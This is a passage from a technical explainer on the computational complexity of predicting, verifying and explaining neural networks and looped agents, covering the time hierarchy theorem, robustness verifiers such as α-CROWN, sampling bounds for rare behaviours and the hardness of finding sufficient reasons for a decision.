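|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a loop of width 4 reach the target? | NP-complete | NEXP-complete | Undecidable | Decidable |
| Does a transformer accept any text? | NP-complete | NEXP-complete | Undecidable | Decidable, but NEXP-hard |
| Does a state space model accept any text? | NP-complete | In NEXP, PSPACE-hard | Undecidable | PSPACE-complete or in EXPSPACE, depending on how the question gives the number of bits |

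(PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.)

### What finite precision changes for an agent

With fixed-width arithmetic, a loop of width 4 has finitely many states. If each of its four values has 32 bits, there are 2¹²⁸ states, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A run must return to an earlier state within that many passes and then repeat itself. Whether the agent ever does X is therefore decidable in principle, by running it until it repeats. But a language model that always picks its most likely next token, reads at most 100,000 tokens and has a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts, so this method could take far too long to be practical.

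Researchers disagree about how much a language model gains by writing down its reasoning, and the answer depends on the model's numerical precision. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the founding proof by Jorge Pérez and colleagues has a transformer write one token for each step of a Turing machine. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues showed in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine when they write out their reasoning.

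Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, object that many proofs of Turing completeness use a different transformer for each input length, or precision that grows with the length. They prove that a single transformer with fixed precision can't evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if it writes out its reasoning, because its position encoding eventually repeats and very small attention weights round to zero. Computing with exact numbers doesn't fully solve the problem. If a transformer has L layers and reads n tokens, changing one earlier token changes the final output by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, so on long texts the model can't keep a fixed margin between the right token and the alternatives.

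Qiao and colleagues then gave fixed-precision transformers an external memory and simple tools and ran them in a loop. For every Turing machine, some agent of this kind computes the same function. The undecidable questions therefore return for an agent that can save and reread files without limit, even though its network uses finite-precision arithmetic.

### Can a predictor foretell one long run?

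If the predictor knows the agent's starting state and all its future inputs, only one run is possible, and running the agent for T steps gives the answer. The evidence against shortcuts for long runs includes a theorem that doesn't depend on unproven assumptions, as the evidence for a single forward pass does.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. Rao (2024, *Lecture 5*) states it for time limits r(n) and t(n) that a machine can compute quickly enough. If r(n) · log r(n) grows more slowly than t(n), then some yes/no problem is solvable in time proportional to t(n) but not in time proportional to r(n). For example, some problems can be solved in time n³ but not in time n².

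The proof uses a diagonal argument, which in terms of prediction goes like this:

1. Suppose a program called Seer can tell, for any program p and input x, whether p answers "yes" to x within T steps, and Seer itself takes far fewer than T steps.
2. Write a program called Contrary. Given the text of a program p, it uses Seer to find out how p would respond to its own text, and then gives the opposite answer. This takes only slightly longer than Seer, so it still takes fewer than T steps.
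3. Give Contrary its own text. If Seer returns "yes", Contrary answers "no". If Seer returns "no", Contrary answers "yes". Seer is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

No general method can predict the result of every T-step computation in far fewer than T steps. A looped network of width 4 can simulate any Turing machine, so the same limit applies to agents built from such loops.

The theorem doesn't show that a particular agent has no shortcut. The loop that finds the greatest common divisor needs about a million passes from (1,000,000, 1), but a predictor who recognizes what it does can find the answer with one division. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) used the diagonal argument to explain why people feel that their decisions are open until they make them. Lloyd showed that any general method of predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decider, but also concluded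 that nobody can shortcut the process of deciding. The second claim doesn't follow, because a shortcut could work for one decider without working for all of them.

Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, made a different objection. The theorem doesn't rule out Alice predicting Bob if she has slightly more computing power than he does. One program can simulate every program that takes n² steps, using about n^2.0001 steps. Similarly, the universal machine in Rao's notes simulates T steps of any given machine in time proportional to T · log T. The theorem therefore can't be made much stronger. Contrary can defeat Seer only because it has time to run Seer, and an agent limited to T steps can't run a predictor that needs more.

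The theorem is also about the number of steps, not the time in seconds. If Alice's computer is ten times as fast as Bob's, she can simulate his computation step by step and finish before he does.

If Alice tells Bob her prediction of what he will do, he can do the opposite, however much computing power she has. Aaronson pointed out that she can avoid this by sealing the prediction in an envelope until Bob has acted. The predictor in Newcomb's problem similarly hides its prediction by using it to decide what to put in a closed box.

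### Computations without shortcuts

The physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what happens at step n is to go through the steps before it. His main examples were cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change together according to a simple rule. A particular agent's loop could also be irreducible, but the time hierarchy theorem doesn't establish this for individual agents.

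Computational irreducibility is hard to define precisely. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, distinguished two conditions for a function f to be irreducible. Computing f(n) must take at least as long as computing f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n) in turn, and every program that computes f(n) must also pass through approximately those earlier values. The powers of 3 are not irreducible, because squaring 3 four times gives 3¹⁶ and computes only 9, 81 and 6,561 along the way. Zwirn proposed a function that might be irreducible, which adds up the k-th binary digit of 3ᵏ for every k up to n and takes the first digit of the sum, but did not prove that it is.

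The definition also compares programs with the fastest possible program, which doesn't always exist. Manuel Blum proved that for some artificial problems, every program has a much faster alternative. Zwirn therefore considers only functions that have a fastest program, ignoring constant factors.

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, conjectured that any machine able to reproduce the outputs of all programs must, regardless of its speed, use some form of step-by-step simulation for most of them. If this is true, a computer that correctly predicts a cook's breakfast would usually have to contain a counterpart of the thoughts that led to it, even if the prediction took a year. Krumm and Müller could not settle the conjecture and had trouble formulating it in a way that was neither trivial nor false.

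A predictor may not need every detail, however. Zwirn cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some cellular automata that seem irreducible have large-scale features that are easy to predict. Whether an agent will do X might be similarly easy to predict.

### Short proofs about long runs

A predictor can sometimes work out what a program will do by proving something about it instead of running it. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives an example in which two programs can read each other's code and each must choose whether to cooperate or defect. A program called FairBot searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise.

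Suppose FairBot plays against a copy of itself with k = 10¹⁰⁰. For large enough k, the two programs cooperate, even though each needs a proof about the other and it seems that both searches will fail and both programs will defect. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists first gave the wrong answer.

The reason is a version of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a function that grows fast enough. Critch proved roughly that if a system of mathematics can prove, for every k, that "if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true", then it can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold.

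Here p(k) is the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy when the limit is k, and f(k) is k. The condition holds because if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. The theorem then provides a single proof that covers all large k. Applying that proof to one value of k adds characters in proportion to the number of digits in k, and 10¹⁰⁰ has only 333 binary digits. The resulting proof is far shorter than k, so FairBot finds it.

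Nobody could confirm this by running the programs. If the proof had 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 50, a search that tried every shorter text first would go through about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ candidates. The theorem proves the outcome in a few pages. The result is also more robust than earlier schemes in which a program cooperated only with an exact copy of itself. Any two sufficiently "fair" programs will cooperate, even if they aren't identical, where a fair program is one that cooperates if there is a short enough proof that its opponent will.

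This doesn't conflict with the time hierarchy theorem, which rules out a fast method that works for all programs but doesn't rule out a short proof about a particular program. Finding such proofs is hard in general, though, because deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most k characters is NP-complete when k is written in unary.

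## Is an approximate answer easier than an exact one?

Most of the theorems so far concern algorithms that must give the exact answer for every network. An algorithm can fall short of this in four ways:

- It may be off by a fixed amount, such as 0.1 (an additive error).
- It may be off by a factor, such as 2.
- It may make random choices and be wrong on rare occasions.
- It may answer "unknown", as long as every definite answer it gives is right.

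For questions about what a network can ever do, the first three kinds of approximation don't help in the worst case. Letting the algorithm answer "unknown" does help, and the leading verification programs start with methods that may do so. For questions about averages, allowing both a small additive error and a small chance of failure turns a very hard problem into an easy one.

### The highest output

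In Soltanalian's network for a 3-SAT formula with m clauses, the highest output is m/3 if some assignment satisfies the formula and at most (m − 1)/3 otherwise. An estimate with an additive error below 1/6 is enough to decide whether the formula is satisfiable. Allowing a larger error doesn't make the problem easier, because multiplying the output weights by 1,000 widens the gap from 1/3 to about 333 and adds only a few digits to each weight.

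Allowing a multiplicative error doesn't make the problem easier, for a similar reason. After we subtract (m − 1)/3 from the output, its highest value is ⅓ if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0 otherwise. We could then decide satisfiability from the sign of an estimate within any factor, so approximating the highest output within any factor is NP-hard. Froese and colleagues showed that the problem stays hard even with few inputs. With d inputs, no algorithm running in time F(d) · Nᶜ achieves any factor unless FPT = W[1].

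A randomized algorithm that answered verification questions correctly 99 percent of the time on every network could also solve every 3-SAT formula with the same reliability. Most theorists believe that no fast algorithm, even a randomized one, can do that.

### The smallest change that flips a decision

People who test image classifiers often ask how much an input must change to flip the decision. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured the change as the sum of the absolute changes to all inputs, and counted a decision as flipped when an output of 0 or less becomes positive. They proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest such change within a factor of (1 − ε) ln n for any constant ε > 0, where n is the number of units. For n = 1,000, ln n is about 6.9.

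Their reduction starts from the set cover problem. Suppose a conference needs interpreters for n languages, each candidate speaks some of them, and the organizers want the smallest team that covers them all. Always hiring the person who adds the most missing languages gives a team at most about ln n times too large, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a noticeably better factor unless P = NP. The network has one input u for each of the d candidates:

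1. For each candidate it computes t = max(0, u − 1 + 1/d) − max(0, 1/d − u). This is −1/d at u = 0, 0 in the middle, and 1/d at u = 1.
2. For each language it takes the largest t among the people who speak it.
3. It outputs the smallest of these results.

With all inputs at 0, the output is −1/d. It becomes positive exactly when every language has a speaker whose input is above 1 − 1/d. The smallest change that flips the decision therefore raises the inputs of the smallest team to just above that value. The total change is just over (1 − 1/d) times the size of the smallest team, or just over 1.5 with four candidates and a smallest team of two. A good estimate of either the total change or the team's size therefore gives a good estimate of the other.

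The n in this construction is the number of languages. Computing the maxima and minima takes additional units, so the constant in front of ln n is smaller if n counts all units. This matters little, because a stronger result follows from the team network of Froese, Grillo and Skutella, whose output f is either positive arbitrarily close to the origin or positive nowhere. If we give the network an extra input t and add max(0, t − 100) to its output, the smallest change from the origin that makes the output positive is either arbitrarily small or 100. Telling these cases apart is NP-hard, so approximating the smallest change within any factor is NP-hard too.

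Weng and colleagues also showed that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, approximating to within the logarithmic factor takes more than about 2^(n^c) steps for some constant c. That hypothesis has since been refuted, so this bound has lost its support. The theorem above is unaffected because it assumes only P ≠ NP.

### How fast the output can change

A network's sensitivity, or Lipschitz constant, is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. For a ReLU network, it is the steepest slope on any linear piece. In Bollig's second toy network, the steepest piece is the one where only A and C are active. There the output rises by 1.08 when x rises by 1, so the constant is 1.08 if we measure distance by adding up the changes to x and y. Knowing the constant would help someone predict the network's decisions. For example, if the output is 2 above a decision threshold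 and the constant is 5, no input change smaller than 0.4 can flip the decision.

Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard for Euclidean distance, even with one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues extended the result to many other ways of measuring distance. With two hidden layers, even approximating the constant within any factor is NP-hard. If f is the output of a network with one hidden layer, the Lipschitz constant of max(0, f) is 0 when f is never positive and above 0 otherwise, so an approximation within any factor would determine whether f is ever positive. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, had earlier ruled out efficient approximation within factors that grow almost in proportion to the network's size, but they assumed the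 Exponential Time Hypothesis, while the newer result assumes only P ≠ NP.

*APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that approximating the Lipschitz constant of a deep network within a factor below 22/21 is NP-hard even if the network has only one input. The construction uses a pair of units that computes max(0, 2x) − 2 max(0, 2x − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Composing twenty such layers gives a function with about a million linear pieces on that interval.

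Approximation is easier in one case, a network with one hidden layer, few inputs and only positive output weights. For Euclidean distance, no algorithm computes the exact Lipschitz constant in time F(d) · Nᶜ, where d is the number of inputs and N is the size of the network's description, unless FPT = W[1]. But Froese and colleagues describe a randomized method by Shenmaier that comes within a fraction ε of the exact value in time (1 + 2/ε)ᵈ times a polynomial. For five inputs and an error of 10 percent, the exponential factor is about four million, regardless of the number of hidden units. One run succeeds with a probability of about 63 percent, and repeating it a few times makes failure unlikely.

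### Verifiers that may answer "unknown"

A verifier is sound if it never wrongly declares a network safe, and complete if it always reaches an answer. Incomplete verifiers are sound and fast, but they sometimes return "unknown". They calculate a range that contains every possible output. If the whole range is acceptable, the property holds. If not, the network may be able to produce an unacceptable output, or the calculated range may be too wide.

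The simplest method passes intervals through the layers. For example, Bollig's first toy network returns the larger of x and y, which here both lie between −1 and 1. Its units are D = max(0, x − y), E = max(0, y) and H = max(0, −y), and its output is D + E − H.

- x − y lies between −2 and 2, so D lies between 0 and 2.
- E and H each lie between 0 and 1.
- The output therefore lies between 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 + 1 − 0 = 3.

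The true range is −1 to 1, but the calculation allows D to be 2, which requires y = −1, while E is 1, which requires y = 1. Such errors multiply with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, replaced some of the intermediate bounds in digit-recognition networks with interval bounds. The final bounds were the same up to rounding in the two-layer network, but off by more than 700 in the six-layer one.

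A better method keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. If a unit's weighted sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, max(0, z) is never above the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l), and never below the line αz for any α between 0 and 1. In the example, D is at most (x − y)/2 + 1, E is at most y/2 + ½, and H is at least −αy. Adding these up, the y/2 terms cancel, and the output is at most

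x/2 + 3/2 + αy.

This can't exceed 2 + α. Weng and colleagues' method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, which here means α = ½ and a bound of 2.5. A later method, α-CROWN, adjusts each slope to improve the final bound, and here it would find α = 0 and a bound of 2. α-CROWN can therefore prove that the output never exceeds 2.2, while Fast-Lin and the interval method return "unknown". For a threshold of 1.5, all three return "unknown".

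These methods take polynomial time, since they mostly multiply weight matrices together. On small networks, Weng and colleagues' provably safe distances were two to three times smaller than the exact ones that Katz and colleagues' program found, but their algorithms were more than 10,000 times faster. The algorithms also handled digit and image classifiers with over 10,000 units in tens of seconds on one processor core. No theorem limits how loose the bounds can be on other networks, and because approximation is also hard, no polynomial-time method can have such a guarantee unless P = NP.

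### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that many fast verifiers are variants of one approach, which replaces each unit separately with a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). For a ReLU unit, the smallest such region is a triangle bounded by the upper line and the two lower lines with α = 0 and α = 1. No method of this kind can give better bounds than a linear program that uses all the triangles.

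Salman and colleagues tested how good that limit is by solving these linear programs for digit and image classifiers, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The results were only slightly better than those of a method that takes much less computation. Attacks, which search for small changes that fool a classifier, needed changes 1.5 to 5 times as large as the ones the linear programs could prove harmless. The smallest change that fools a classifier lies somewhere between these two sizes.

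In the toy example, the triangles give an upper bound of 2, although the output never exceeds 1. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites a proof by Baader and colleagues that triangles can't give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers, not only those with Bollig's weights.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier by describing a unit in terms of all its inputs instead of only their weighted sum. Since x is at most 1, D = max(0, x − y) can't exceed 1 − y. Adding this inequality to the triangles lowers the bound in the example from 2 to 1.5. Another way past the barrier is to consider several units together. E and H always satisfy E − H = y, which their separate triangles don't imply. Adding this equation too lowers the bound to (1 − y) + y = 1,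 which is exact.

Mao and colleagues proved that considering units together doesn't always give exact bounds. Their example is a network with two inputs between −1 and 1, a first layer with outputs a and b, and a final output of |a − 1| + |b − 1|. The first layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1), and the network's lowest output is 1. Any convex region that contains the first two points also contains (1, 1), where the formula gives 0, so a verifier that describes each layer by a convex region can't prove a lower bound above 0, even if it considers all the units in each layer together. They also showed that this error can be arbitrarily large, and that the problem remains for methods that consider any fixed number of layers at once.

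A verifier can tighten a loose bound in two ways. It can add units that don't change the network's function but make the layer-by-layer description exact, or it can divide the input set. In one example, cutting the square of inputs in half along the line where the second input is 0 raises the bound from 0 to ⅔, and one more cut in each half gives the exact answer, 1.

Current complete verifiers use the second remedy, splitting cases by whether a unit is active and computing fast bounds for each part, as in the procedure that Isac and colleagues describe. Once a split fixes a unit's state, that unit no longer adds any error. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) argues that how well this scales depends on which unit is split. Suppose we want to prove that the toy network's output never exceeds 1.2. Splitting on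 whether D is active gives upper bounds of 1.5 and 1, so only one part needs a further split. Splitting on the sign of y first gives 5/3 and 4/3, so both parts need another.

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won an annual competition from 2021 to 2024, computes bounds for thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor.

### How often does the network do X?

If a network's inputs are n yes/no features and all 2ⁿ combinations are equally likely, computing exactly how often the network does X is #P-hard. Soltanalian's network returns m/3 exactly when the input satisfies the formula, so the share of inputs on which it returns m/3, multiplied by 2ⁿ, is the number of satisfying assignments. For the eight-clause formula G, that share is ⅛.

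Computing exact frequencies is #P-hard even for a single weighted sum, a network that is trivial to verify. For the weights 3, 5 and 7, five of the eight possible inputs give a sum of at most 9. With n large weights, finding this number amounts to counting the ways to fill a knapsack without exceeding its weight limit, which is #P-complete. Approximating the count is easier. Martin Dyer showed in 2003 that a fast randomized algorithm can do so to within 1 percent.

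For a network with a hidden layer, allowing the estimate to be off by some factor no longer makes the problem easy. If a formula has 100 variables and one satisfying assignment, the network returns m/3 on one input in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, the network never returns m/3. An estimate within any factor of the true frequency would distinguish these two cases, so finding such an estimate is NP-hard. Approximating the frequency is still probably easier than computing it exactly. Larry Stockmeyer showed in the 1980s that a randomized algorithm with access to a fast 3-SAT solver could closely approximate any such count, and theorists don't expect such an algorithm to be able to compute exact counts.

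An additive error makes the problem easy, as long as a small chance of failure is acceptable. Run the network on N randomly drawn inputs and report the share on which it does X. By a bound that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, the chance that this share is off by more than ε is at most δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most one percentage point and a 5 percent chance of failure, 18,445 runs are enough. This number doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs. Reducing the chance of failure to one in a million raises it only to about 72,500, but making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs.

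An estimate accurate to within one percentage point is of little use for rare behaviour. If an agent does X once in a million runs on average, there is a 98 percent chance that it never does X in 18,445 runs. The resulting estimate of zero is well within the permitted error, but an agent that handles a million requests a day will do X about once a day. The table shows how many runs it takes to learn more, with 95 percent confidence.

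| Goal | X happens once in 100 runs | X happens once in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| See X at least once | 299 | 3.0 million |
| Estimate its frequency to within a tenth of its value | 38,000 | 384 million |
| The same, using Hoeffding's bound | 1.8 million | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |

The second row is much lower than the third because the outcome of a run varies less when the event is rare, which Hoeffding's bound ignores. At one second per run, 384 million runs take about 12 years on one machine. A method that deduced the frequency from the weights with less work would avoid these runs. Three million runs without X support the claim that X happens less than once in a million runs, but no number of random runs can prove that the frequency is zero.

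### When the weights themselves are uncertain

In all these problems the predictor knows the weights exactly. In practice a chip may store them imprecisely, or radiation may alter them. The question is then whether some weights within a given tolerance of the intended ones, combined with some allowed input, produce an unsafe output. Wurm (2026) proved in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that this problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals. This class contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes all of NP and lies within PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is larger than NP.

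The result holds even for networks without ReLU units. Linear programming can verify these networks when the weights are known, but when the weights are unknown, the network multiplies unknown numbers by each other. Wurm's proof starts from a problem whose unknowns lie between ½ and 2 and whose conditions all have the form a + b = c or a · b = 1. The network's only input is fixed at 1, and each unknown becomes an uncertain weight, so a unit that multiplies the input by this weight outputs the unknown. To require a · b = 1, the proof uses another uncertain weight q in two places. One unit outputs q and another outputs q · a, and an output is unsafe only if the first equals b and the second equals 1.

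A small example shows why the earlier argument for membership in NP fails. The conditions a · b = 1 and b + b = a have only one solution in the allowed range, a = √2 and b = 1/√2. The only weights that produce the unsafe output are therefore irrational, so we can't write them as fractions to use as evidence.

For a network with P weights, the problem remains complete for this class even if manufacturing is precise enough to keep every tolerance below 1/P², 1/P³ or any other fixed power of 1/P. However, Wurm's proof relies on using the same weight in two places, as convolutional networks do, and on many weights being uncertain at once. It is unknown how hard the problem is if each weight is used only once and has its own tolerance, or if only one weight is uncertain.

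Interval bounds are still sound when the weights are uncertain, but they are even looser than with known weights. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the number it multiplies lies between 2 and 3, the product lies between 1.8 and 3.3.

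## How hard is it to explain a single decision?

Explaining a network's decision on one input means comparing that input with others. A loan applicant may ask which facts settled a rejection, and an answer is correct only if the network rejects everyone who shares those facts. Another applicant may ask what would have changed the outcome, which is a question about people who differ from them. Both questions cover many inputs, so they can be much harder than the decision itself. (Explanations can also name units inside the network, which is a separate problem.)

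### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A majority vote over three binary features a, b and c outputs 1 if at least two of them are 1, so it outputs 1 on the input (1, 1, 0).

The set {a, b} is a sufficient reason, because two votes of 1 make a majority whatever c is. The set {a, c} is not, because (1, 0, 0) gives 0. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any one feature leaves a set that is no longer sufficient, and minimum if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. The set {a, b} is both minimal and minimum.

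A contrastive reason is a set of features whose values we can change to flip the decision. Changing a alone or b alone flips it, but changing c alone does not, so the smallest contrastive reason has one feature. A set is a sufficient reason exactly when the features outside it do not form a contrastive reason.

Minimal and minimum reasons differ if c counts double, so that the output is 1 when a + b + 2c is at least 2. On the input (1, 1, 1), both {c} and {a, b} are minimal, but only {c} is minimum.

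### The founding result

Barceló and colleagues compared these questions across three types of model with yes/no inputs. A perceptron is a network without hidden layers that outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. Both votes above are perceptrons. A decision tree tests one feature after another until it reaches a leaf with an answer.

| Question | Perceptron | Decision tree | Network with hidden layers |
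|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features flip the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs that share these features get the answer 1? | #P-complete | Polynomial time | #P-complete |

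The results for trees also hold for free binary decision diagrams, in which branches may merge again but no path tests a feature twice.

For a perceptron, we can rank the features by how much changing each one could lower the weighted sum, and keep the top ones. In the vote where c counts double, changing c lowers the sum by 2, and changing a or b lowers it by 1. Keeping c fixed leaves a sum of at least 2, so {c} is enough to guarantee the decision.

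For a decision tree, we can easily check whether a set of features is enough to determine the answer. We delete every branch that contradicts the fixed features and see whether a leaf with a different answer remains. Finding the smallest such set is NP-complete, which Barceló and colleagues proved by a reduction from the dominating set problem. That problem is to decide whether we can choose k nodes in a directed graph without cycles so that every other node has an edge from a chosen node.

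For a network with hidden layers, even the smallest change to the input that flips the output is hard to find. The proof uses the earlier problem of covering every corridor with cameras, known as vertex cover. The network has an input for each junction, which is 1 if the junction has a camera and 0 if not. For each corridor, it has a unit max(0, 1 − x − y), where x and y are the inputs for the corridor's two ends, so the unit is 1 only if neither end has a camera. The network outputs 1 when all these units are 0. If the building starts with no cameras, the smallest change that flips the output adds the fewest cameras that cover every corridor.

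Checking a proposed sufficient reason is also hard. Suppose one network outputs 1 exactly when F is true and another exactly when G is true, where F and G are the eight-clause formulas from the discussion of verification. Both networks output 0 on (1, 1, 1). No assignment satisfies F, so its network always outputs 0, and the empty set is a sufficient reason for that output. G is true at (0, 0, 0), so the empty set is not sufficient for its network, but any single feature is. Deciding whether the empty set is a sufficient reason is therefore as hard as deciding whether a formula has no satisfying assignment.

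Finding a smallest reason combines the two difficulties. The question is whether some set of at most k features fixes the decision, whatever values the other features take. A proposed set can be checked quickly for a tree, but for a network the check is itself coNP-complete. Having to search over sets as well puts the problem on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Most theorists believe that even a computer with an instant 3-SAT solver could not solve it in polynomial time.

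### One verification call per feature

A minimal reason is much easier to get than a minimum one:

1. Start with all the features.
2. Pick a feature and ask a verification program whether the remaining ones are still a sufficient reason. If they are, drop the feature. If not, keep it.
3. Go on until every feature has had its turn.

One pass is enough because if a set fails to fix the decision, every smaller set fails too, so a feature that the method could not drop earlier cannot become droppable later. For an image of 784 pixels, this takes 784 verification calls, while there are about 10²³⁶ sets of pixels. If the verifier sometimes returns "unknown", we can keep the feature in those cases, and the result is still a sufficient reason, though perhaps not a minimal one.

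The weakness of this method is that its result depends on the order in which it tries to drop features. In the vote where c counts double, trying to drop c first leads to {a, b}, and trying to drop a first leads to {c}. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) proved that the number of minimal reasons for one decision can grow almost as fast as 2ⁿ. In a majority vote over 101 features that are all 1, any 51 of them form a minimal reason, so the decision has about 2 × 10²⁹ equally short reasons.

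For a system that keeps reacting to its surroundings, a reason is a set of events in an endless record. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (2026) proves that checking such a reason is PSPACE-complete.

### Explaining all decisions at once

A global sufficient reason is a set of features that is a sufficient reason for every input. Bassan and colleagues proved that finding the smallest one for a network is coNP-complete. This is easier than finding the smallest reason for one decision, which is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Every model has exactly one minimal global reason, which consists of the features that affect the output on at least one input. The one-pass method therefore finds it regardless of the order in which it checks the features.

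However, this reason is often uninformative. In the majority vote, it contains all three features because each decides the outcome when the other two disagree. It is mainly useful for showing that a feature such as gender never affects a loan decision.

Perceptrons show the opposite pattern. Finding a smallest reason for one decision takes polynomial time, but the global version of the problem is coNP-complete. Suppose the weights are 30, 50, 70 and 1. If the threshold is 81, the feature with weight 1 matters, because 30 + 50 reaches the threshold only with the extra 1. If the threshold is 91, that feature never matters, because no combination of the other weights adds up to 90. With many large weights, checking whether some of them add up to a given number is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete.

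### Reasons that hold most of the time

A strict sufficient reason must include enough features to rule out every exception, however rare. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) relaxes this, requiring only that the decision stay the same with probability at least δ when the other features take random values. In the majority vote, fixing a at 1 keeps the output at 1 in three of the four remaining cases, so {a} is enough when δ = 0.75.

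This relaxation makes the exact problem harder. For ½ ≤ δ < 1, it is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems that would be in NP if we could instantly tell whether more than half of a set of cases have some property. By Toda's theorem, this class contains the whole polynomial hierarchy.

Sampling makes the check easy if we only need to distinguish sets that keep the decision with probability δ from those below δ − 0.1. Then 220 runs give the right answer at least two thirds of the time, and repeating the test makes errors rare. Finding the smallest set is still hard, even approximately. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate its size within a factor of d^(1−α) for any constant α > 0, where d is the number of features and naming all of them already achieves a factor of d.

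Their proof hides a formula inside the choice of features. Take a formula with ten variables and δ = 0.9:

- Each variable gets seven input features and counts as true only if all seven are 1.
- A further block contains 10,000 features.
- The model outputs 1 if the formula is true or the whole block is 1. The input to explain has 1 everywhere.

A variable is true when its seven features are fixed and false with probability 127/128 when they are left random. If some assignment satisfies the formula, fixing at most 70 features therefore keeps the output at 1 more than 90 percent of the time. If no assignment does, only the block can produce a 1, and the set of fixed features must include all 10,000 in the block. Estimating the set's size within a factor of 100 would therefore be enough to determine whether the formula is satisfiable. With a longer block, the same holds for looser estimates.

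In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) studied reasons that only have to preserve the network's decision when the remaining features are set to fixed values, such as black for all the remaining pixels. Checking such a reason takes a single run of the network, but finding the smallest one is still NP-complete, and approximating its size within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard for n features.

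The one-pass method also stops working when reasons are probabilistic. If we fix only a = 1, the majority vote outputs 1 with probability ¾. If we also fix c at its actual value, 0, the probability falls to ½. Adding a feature to a reason can therefore lower the probability, so a set from which we cannot drop any single feature may still contain a smaller reason.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, proved that this problem disappears when the probabilities are averaged. They give each set of features S a value v(S) and look for a small set whose value is at least δ. For a sufficient reason, v(S) is the probability that the decision stays the same when S is fixed. For a contrastive reason, it is the probability that the decision changes when S varies. The global versions average these probabilities over all inputs, and the averages never fall when a set grows.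 In the majority vote, the average probability of keeping the decision is 0.5 with nothing fixed, 0.625 with one feature fixed, 0.75 with two and 1 with three.

If the inputs come from a finite data set, the one-pass method finds a minimal global reason in polynomial time, even for a neural network, whereas finding a minimal reason for a single decision is NP-hard. If the features are also independent, a greedy method finds a global contrastive reason whose size is within a factor proportional to ln |D| of the smallest, where |D| is the number of inputs in the data set. For a single decision, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any approximation factor unless P = NP, even when the data set has one entry. The global guarantees cover only the data set, so an explanation that is correct on all of it can still fail on an input outside it.

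### Shapley values

Many explanation tools give each feature a score instead of selecting a set. The most studied score is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953. Suppose we reveal the features of an input one at a time in random order, while the unrevealed features stay random, and track the probability that the output is 1. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in that probability when we reveal it.

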